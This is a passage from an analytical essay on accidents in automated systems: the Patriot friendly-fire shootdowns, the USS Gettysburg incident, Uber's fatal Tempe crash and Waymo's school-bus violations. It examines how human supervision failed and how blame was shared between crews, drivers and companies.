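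Keeping crews alert was also difficult. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to do it through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this, and that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. On that view, having soldiers in the van barely raised *q* above zero.

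It may be unfair to accuse the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado of "automation bias". They accepted the computer's classification, but nobody had given them much reason to doubt it. The people who had seen the test results did have reason, yet they kept fielding the system with instructions to trust it. Hawley similarly warns against laying too much blame on crews who did what the Army had trained them to do.

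It is also unclear how far the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire. The Ministry of Defence says the crew chose to launch, whereas Hawley implies that batteries were already running in automatic mode. The crew therefore either approved the computer's mistake or failed to stop it. In the second shootdown, the system clearly fired automatically, after someone unintentionally removed the last barrier to launch.

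The investigations treated the operators of the two batteries differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. For the F/A-18, the Army's board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted. He argued that the order was ambiguous only because commanders had kept launchers on standby while using an automatic mode in which "ready" meant "fire", and that the director was the last person to handle that combination.

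### The case for speed

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Hawley reports that Vane commissioned the study because of this rate.

The operators can reply that the percentage depends as much on how many missiles Iraq fired as on Patriot's performance. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the areas Patriot defended and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have made up 0.2% of engagements. Patriot's designers and trainers had prepared for an attack of that kind. The Defense Science Board accepts that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation and crews who trust the software. Hawley agrees that a large salvo of ballistic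 missiles could overwhelm people who insisted on approving every shot.

Delay could also be deadly on a smaller scale. The coalition feared chemical warheads, and Dhahran had shown what a single unstopped Scud could do. In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. A rough comparison weighs two quantities:

lives saved = missiles × chance of stopping each × deaths per unstopped missile

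lives lost = friendly flights × chance of a mistaken shootdown × deaths per shootdown

Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft killed three people. If Patriot stopped all nine missiles, it saved more lives than it took as long as those missiles would have killed more than three people in total. That seems likely enough for missiles aimed at troops and bases.

This is a good defence of using Patriot, and of using it quickly against ballistic missiles, but a weaker one of the choices that led to the shootdowns. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles, loaded Mode 1 codes and return routes that avoided the batteries would have protected aircraft without slowing the response to a ballistic missile. In 2003 the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, and self-defence was the only reason to engage an object like the Tornado.

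Commanders had a good idea of how many aircraft they would fly, although they could not know how many missiles Iraq would fire. The Defense Science Board calculates that 60 batteries and 41,000 sorties created millions of occasions on which a battery might observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone. With only nine real missiles to engage, keeping friendly aircraft to 1% of engagements would have required fewer than one mistaken shot in about 450,000 sorties. Patriot was unlikely to achieve that rate because it had known classification errors and an unreliable IFF.

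### What commanders changed, and what it cost

The standby order was a sensible idea that failed its first serious test. It added a step between the computer's classification of a target and the launch, but a crew could complete that step by getting ready, without confirming the target.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. A battery now needed permission from an Air Force controller for each engagement. This ruled out fully automatic firing in practice, though Hawley mentions no separate ban on automatic mode. It also nearly ruled out missile defence, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. In Hawley's words, the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned how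 many deaths the restriction might have caused. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements in 2017.

In the expected-harm model, the restriction eliminated unsupervised firings but also most of the protection. Commanders could instead have forbidden only self-defence shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles and left the batteries free to engage ballistic missiles. That would have protected an aircraft in the Tornado's position. It would not have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, because the computer had reported a ballistic missile and only a check against another radar would have shown that the missile did not exist.

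The British recommendations were more modest. Every aircraft should complete an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit should display a warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures would help crews discover a failure, because the existing procedures for flying without IFF were useless to a crew that did not know theirs had failed.

The US Army took longer to learn, although it changed the chain of command to increase oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews how to question the computer's classifications. In the Army's 2006 tests of new Patriot software, Hawley found that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Yet the request to release the software barely mentioned the human problems. Hawley was still reporting similar errors in 2017, especially when tests departed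 from the script and crews faced situations they had not practised.

### The USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

The US Navy repeated several of the same failures two decades later. Shortly before 2 am local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. The first jet's crew survived by ejecting before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

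IFF was again unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which lists several kinds of intermittent IFF failure on the ship and repeated losses of Link 16, the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft. Crew members had noticed these faults in the preceding weeks, but nobody reported them properly up the chain of command. The people on watch that night did not know IFF was down and acted on what the investigators call a "false belief" that both systems were working.

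Other sources of information were poor too. A radar aircraft overhead had radar problems, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The Link 16 data link had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser ran the group's air defence, yet it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on the Houthis. Its crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

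Even after the first launch, people were slow to intervene. A lawyer on the group's staff noticed signs that the target was friendly, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute, but the officer in charge of the battle watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available, and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 but has not published the other penalties. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk from the group's equipment and its crews' proficiency, an unusually clear acceptance of an operator's responsibility. Each fault might have been tolerable alone, but it was Wikoff's job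 to judge whether the group could fight safely with all of them together.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully. It is incomplete because it does not mention IFF or Link 16, even though naval officers told reporters that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting such defects in Aegis, the ships' automated command and weapons control system.

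Automation's role in the *Gettysburg* shootdown is only partly established. Faulty IFF and data links misled the crew, but investigators treated the launch as the captain's decision, and no published finding indicates that Aegis fired on its own. Published accounts do not make clear whether software or a sailor first labelled the jets as missiles.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

On 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the American war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said all six crew members had ejected safely. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Patriot battery was responsible. It presented the incident as a warning about AI but acknowledged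 that the cause was unknown.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted jet. TWZ relayed a similar Wall Street Journal report, which it could not confirm, and thought the damage to one of the aircraft fitted an attack from the air. An October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause. It is therefore not established whether automation played a role in Kuwait, and the incident cannot show whether anyone learned or forgot the lessons of 2003.

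The same caution applies to a US F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", which could describe a pilot's misjudgement or a false identification by the aircraft's equipment.

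## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a supervisor with too little time

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber had put a safety driver in the car to catch the software's mistakes. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car gave no warning until the last 0.2 seconds.

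Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was both operator and developer because it ran the tests and built the driving software, which it installed in a Volvo XC90. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was the user. She set none of the limits on the car's use, although accident investigators call her the "vehicle operator".

### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

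The software sorted each object it detected into a class: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and from the object's earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Working out a velocity takes at least two positions:

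velocity = (latest position − earlier position) / elapsed time

After each change the software had only one, so it usually assumed that the object was standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
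| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path. Even when it classified her the same way long enough to measure her movement, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle would. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds she had moved too far into the lane for that to work.

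The car reported no sensor faults. It failed because the software's categories did not match how people use the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians who intend to cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it recognised someone as a pedestrian and tracked them without interruption, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

### A delay to prevent false alarms

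When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had designed this delay, known as "action suppression", for situations that called for very hard or abrupt braking. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the software would brake violently for a danger that did not exist.

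False alarms were therefore a known failure, and Uber dealt with them by relying on the driver. But the car did not alert the driver when the delay began, so the driver had to notice the hazard unaided in the situations where Uber did not trust its software to act.

The worry about needless braking was reasonable. Since September 2016, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these, but a car that brakes abruptly at 45 mph endangers whoever is behind it. An alert to the driver would have avoided that risk, although drivers who hear many false alerts may learn to ignore them.

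When the delay ended, the software still did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether, and by then it could not. The car sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The one-second delay alone probably did not determine the outcome. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, and Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes could take 1.4 seconds to reach full force. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking immediately within that limit would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The software lost more time earlier,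 when it repeatedly discarded its record of Herzberg's movement.

### What Uber decided before the crash

Uber at first put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's behaviour on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to a single driver. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the recording and that using one driver let it run more cars. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber says cost was not a factor. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (November 2019).

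Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. News coverage tended to conflate this with the one-second delay. Fortune (2019), for instance, wrote that the automated braking had been disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". But according to the NTSB, Volvo's system was turned off because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not rank competing commands from the two systems.

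Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed track with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

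Supervision of the drivers was weak. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but managers checked the recordings only occasionally, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash. According to Wired, one supervisor told investigators that the company did not want drivers to feel spied on.

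Uber had ample reason to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people doing so. Uber even trained its drivers with motorised dummies that moved into the road, but its software could not predict such crossings.

At least one warning reached senior people. Wired reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers on 13 March, five days before the crash. He urged them to put a second person back in every car and to cut the fleet sharply, which would make an accident much less likely. Uber could not have hired and trained hundreds of drivers in five days, but it could have put two in each car immediately by running half as many cars.

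In the expected-harm model, Uber had been raising *n*, the number of uses, while lowering *q*, the chance of rescue. By late 2017 its cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, told Wired that a lone driver would normally test only more mature software, and that his fellow trainers were "very uneasy" about the switch to one driver per car.

### How long an attentive driver would have had

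A driver who waited for the car's alert had 0.2 seconds to react, which is too short for anyone. The expert workshop reported in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) treated Tempe as an example of how people often have too little time to react when an autonomous system needs them to take control.

An attentive driver would have had much longer, two to four seconds by the NTSB's estimate, to see Herzberg and start braking. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when she was about 74 metres ahead under street lights.

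That estimate looks cautious. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time remaining. But a car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would have covered in the same time without braking, so full braking could have begun about a second later and still stopped the car before it reached her.

The dashboard video made the crash look harder to avoid than it was. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much further than the video shows. In a police test four days later, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph spotted a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres away.

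Vasquez was looking down from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. During the trip, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout.

Accounts differ on what she was looking at instead of the road. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records show no input at that time. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, though the camera's angle hid the place where the agency believes the phone was. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers later said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. If that is true, the case against Uber is stronger, because its own messages would have been distracting her.

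### The NTSB's finding and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. Automation complacency means paying too little attention to a system that rarely fails, and is closely related to automation bias. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

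Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB was inconsistent in ranking the driver as the main cause and the job Uber had designed as a contributing one. The NTSB itself had explained that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and Vasquez had completed the same loop dozens of times. If lost vigilance was the normal result of the job, the ranking seems odd. The objection is persuasive for a driver whose mind wandered, but less so for one who chose to look at a phone. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, placed more weight on the overall pattern and called the events "predictable except for the exact time and place".

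Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, an updated version recognised Herzberg 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

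The company also put a second person back in the car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It moved its own radars to another frequency and decided which system's braking commands would take priority, so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. Solving the radar and braking problems took nine months at most, so Uber could probably have done it before the crash.

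Uber also restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph. The company said that removing the delay did not increase false alarms at 25 mph. Uber might still have needed the delay at 45 mph, but it could have tested at lower speeds from the start.

### Who answered in court

Prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, reviewed the case because those in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had previously worked with Uber. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, the Yavapai county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. Polk added that the collision video probably did not depict events accurately and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according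 to Fortune.

Maricopa County later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

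Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona and paid a settlement, but only the safety driver was convicted of a crime. The NTSB's finding did not require that result. The agency determines the causes of accidents, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

### The moral crumple zone

This outcome seems to fit Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies the term to people who take the blame for a failure although they had only limited control over an automated system. These people shield the technology and its makers, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Elish draws on earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

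The obvious reply is that Vasquez's control was not very limited, since she had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time. She had agreed to supervise the car, completed three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones. She meets Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral blame because she had a duty, a practical choice and good reason to foresee the danger.

This reply justifies blaming Vasquez but does not clear Uber. The company knew that drivers used their phones, had cameras that could show this, and removed the colleague who might have told them to stop. Two drivers Uber had dismissed for taking photographs told Wired that they would not have taken them with a second person in the car. Like Vasquez, Uber had a duty, a choice and the relevant knowledge, and its decisions affected every car in the fleet. Elish's idea is most useful here for explaining why the company's share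 of the blame is easy to overlook.

### Experiments on blame

Research from the year of the crash suggests that people do overlook it. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), participants read short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian, then rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility. A main driver controlled the car and a backup driver could override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine. The ratings for a machine combined those for the car and its manufacturer.

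In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian. Participants then blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, whether human or machine. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, as at Tempe. In these cases, participants blamed the machine less if it shared control with a human.

In the second of the three studies, with 382 participants in the main analysis, the machine's average rating was 75.6 when it drove alone but 59.5 when it had a human backup. The regression results imply a rating of about 70 for that human. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine driver scored 68.0 with a machine backup and 57.2 with a human one, although it behaved identically in both cases. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that machines cannot do better does not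 explain the difference.

The effect disappeared in the third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The stories were also much simpler than the Tempe case, with neither a driver watching a phone nor a company that had cut its staff, so they cannot show how people would divide the blame if they knew both facts. The results do suggest that people blame a human backup, and blame the manufacturer less because of it, even without any sign of gross negligence. Awad and colleagues conclude that lawsuits decided by juries may put too little pressure on manufacturers, and that government safety rules may work better.

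### Measuring the human contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer approached the division of responsibility mathematically. In *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2020), they measure how much of an outcome comes from the person and how much from the machine. The measure uses entropy, written *H*, which expresses in bits how unpredictable something is:

human contribution = H(outcome, given what the machine did) / H(outcome)

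The person's contribution is zero if the machine's output always determines the outcome, because the numerator is then zero, and it is one if the output gives no information about the outcome.

In an invented example, a machine recommends braking in half of all cases, and a person overrides 10% of its recommendations to brake and 10% of its recommendations not to. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the person's contribution is 47%. If the person overrides only 1% of each kind, the contribution falls to 8%.

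Douer and Meyer later tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of automated systems of varying quality. Its predictions correlated strongly with both the participants' measured contributions and how responsible they felt. The main exception was that participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was better than they were.

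The measure averages causal responsibility over many occasions and does not measure duty. A safety driver may contribute almost nothing to thousands of uneventful trips and still have a duty to prevent the one collision. An operator also cannot use the measure to estimate *q*, because if failures are rare, a driver who stops every failure and a driver who never looks up will both score close to zero. To tell them apart before a crash, Uber would have had to stage failures on a closed course, after hours of uneventful driving, and count how many its drivers caught.

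## Driverless taxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Uber's test car in Tempe had a safety driver who could have braked. A driverless taxi has no safety driver, so its operator has to deal with a known weakness before the trip begins. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, faced this problem when its taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children.

American school buses flash red lights and extend a *stop arm*, a sign that swings out from the side, while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped, because a child may be about to cross the road. Waymo's taxis broke this law in Austin at least two dozen times during the 2025–26 school year, with no reported injuries.

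Waymo owns the cars and writes their driving software, so it is both operator and developer. The closest thing to a user is either the passenger or a *remote assistant*, a person in a distant office who answers questions the car sends.

### The fault and the fix

The first case to attract attention happened in Atlanta. A Waymo car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and turned left around it, according to *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign were not visible from the car, NewsNation reported in *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025.

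The news led the Austin Independent School District to check footage from the cameras on its buses, which are there to catch drivers who pass illegally. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the footage showed a series of violations.

Waymo gave its explanation in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that change, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. The Patriot's clock had failed in a similar way, after programmers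 improved one part of the software but left a related part unchanged.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 cars, which needed no further work because they already had the update.

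Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from before the update was complete. The school district had counted 19 violations by then. The difference may be due to paperwork, or some violations may have had another cause that the update did not address.

### Violations after the update

On 5 November, the day the update began, Waymo wrote to the district about its software changes. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo's letter. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

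These five incidents show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they do not prove that the correction failed. NewsNation dates the most recent to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating the fleet, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

Later violations are stronger evidence. The district reported another on 1 December, according to Republic World (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, puts the district's count at 24 by mid-January. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January and later added an incident from 25 March 2026, according to Audacy.

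On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the software update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If that total includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must also include at least 20 later ones, far more than Austin's school district has made public.

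The query does not establish that the correction failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school bus citations since March. The lack of citations is fairly good evidence that the correction worked in Austin, where every school bus has cameras, although the period includes a summer holiday. It is weaker evidence elsewhere. In Atlanta, for example, reports depend on somebody seeing the car, as the safety researcher Phil Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

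### Why nobody could step in

A Waymo may be empty, and if there is a passenger, they have no brake pedal to press. They can ask the car to pull over, but they would first have to notice the bus, know the law and realise that the car was about to break it.

A remote assistant does not watch each car continuously and normally becomes involved when a car requests help. In the fault that Waymo described, the software reached a definite but wrong conclusion, so nothing obvious would have triggered a request. Even an assistant who was watching would have had little time. By a rough calculation, a car that pulls away gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, travels the 12-metre length of a large school bus in four seconds. The assistant would have to notice the movement, understand it and get a command to the car within that time.

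According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for an oncoming school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

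The car was waiting for an answer, so lack of time did not cause the failure. The remote assistant, who was meant to correct the software, gave it incorrect data, and once the car moved off nobody could catch the mistake. In the expected-harm model, an operator has to count remote assistance as a possible source of failure as well as a chance of rescue. Waymo could have programmed its cars to stay stopped whenever their cameras detected flashing lights, whatever the assistant answered, though some cars would then wait needlessly behind a bus with a broken signal.

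Five human drivers passed the same bus, four before the Waymo and one after it, so the assistant's mistake is not evidence that a human driver would have done better.

### The request to pause service

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped or planned to. The district told Reuters that Waymo refused, and Republic World reports that the company did not explain why. The district repeated its request in January. The Verge Today reports that after a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was developing fixes and collecting data with the district on different lighting patterns, but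 did not commit to stopping in the meantime.

Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and asks why a company should keep its cars on the road while it tries one repair after another. The failure was also unusually easy to avoid, because school buses run at known hours on known routes, and some districts publish the buses' positions in tracking apps. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used this information to keep its cars away from buses, or put safety drivers in the cars during school runs.

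Waymo had a reasonable case at first. It had found a specific cause and corrected it in every car, and it knew of no collision. It also told NHTSA that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians. That safeguard is real but works less well for a child who steps out from behind something. On 23 January a Waymo struck a child who had run from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Education Week (2026) reports that her injuries were minor.

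The district's demand would also have removed cars from streets with no bus in sight, for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo's refusal in late November, days after it completed the update, was defensible. Running without any special limit became much harder to defend after the violations of December and January, because Waymo could no longer assume that the update had solved the problem.

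### When Waymo did stop

Waymo has restricted service over other known failures. In spring 2026 it recalled its software because cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While it worked on a repair, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Cars still entered flooded areas, and in May the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas (SFist, 2026).

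Waymo acted even faster over closed freeway lanes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The same committee had ordered a software correction for the school bus fault.

The difference may be because a taxi that avoids freeways can still reach most places by other roads, whereas a pause during school runs cancels rides at the busiest times. Another possible reason is that Waymo had a repair ready for the school bus fault but not for the others. However, Waymo did suspend service in four cities, which shows that it was willing to cancel rides altogether when it judged the danger serious enough.

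The freeway case also shows how hard it is to know when to end a pause. After Waymo returned to freeways, its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. This time it took a regulator to stop the service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets. On 30 November it was reported to have recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the problem, though it had no permanent repair yet. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

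### The argument from average safety

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. In December 2025, Peña said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By June 2026, the company claimed 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, over more than 170 million miles. It now claims 95% fewer serious crashes (20 times fewer).

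If these figures are right, stopping the cars puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will travel with human drivers instead. A reader of Koopman's article makes this point by asking whether a few rare weaknesses are worth accepting if the result is many fewer deaths and injuries.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose that a pause moves 50,000 miles of travel a week to human drivers, who cause 0.2 serious injuries per million miles, and that Waymo's rate is 95% lower. The pause then adds

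50,000 × (0.2 − 0.01) / 1,000,000 = 0.0095 serious injuries a week.

The district measured 1.5 violations a week. To make up for the added injuries, the pause would have to prevent violations that each carry a risk of serious injury of at least

0.0095 / 1.5 ≈ 0.6%, or about 1 in 160.

The real risk is probably lower. The Verge Today reports that NHTSA attributed 61 deaths to illegal passing of school buses between 2000 and 2023, about 2.5 a year nationwide. Illegal passing may be common, since five human drivers passed a single bus in the January incident. If so, very few violations are fatal, and the district's eight-hour pause could have caused more injuries than it prevented.

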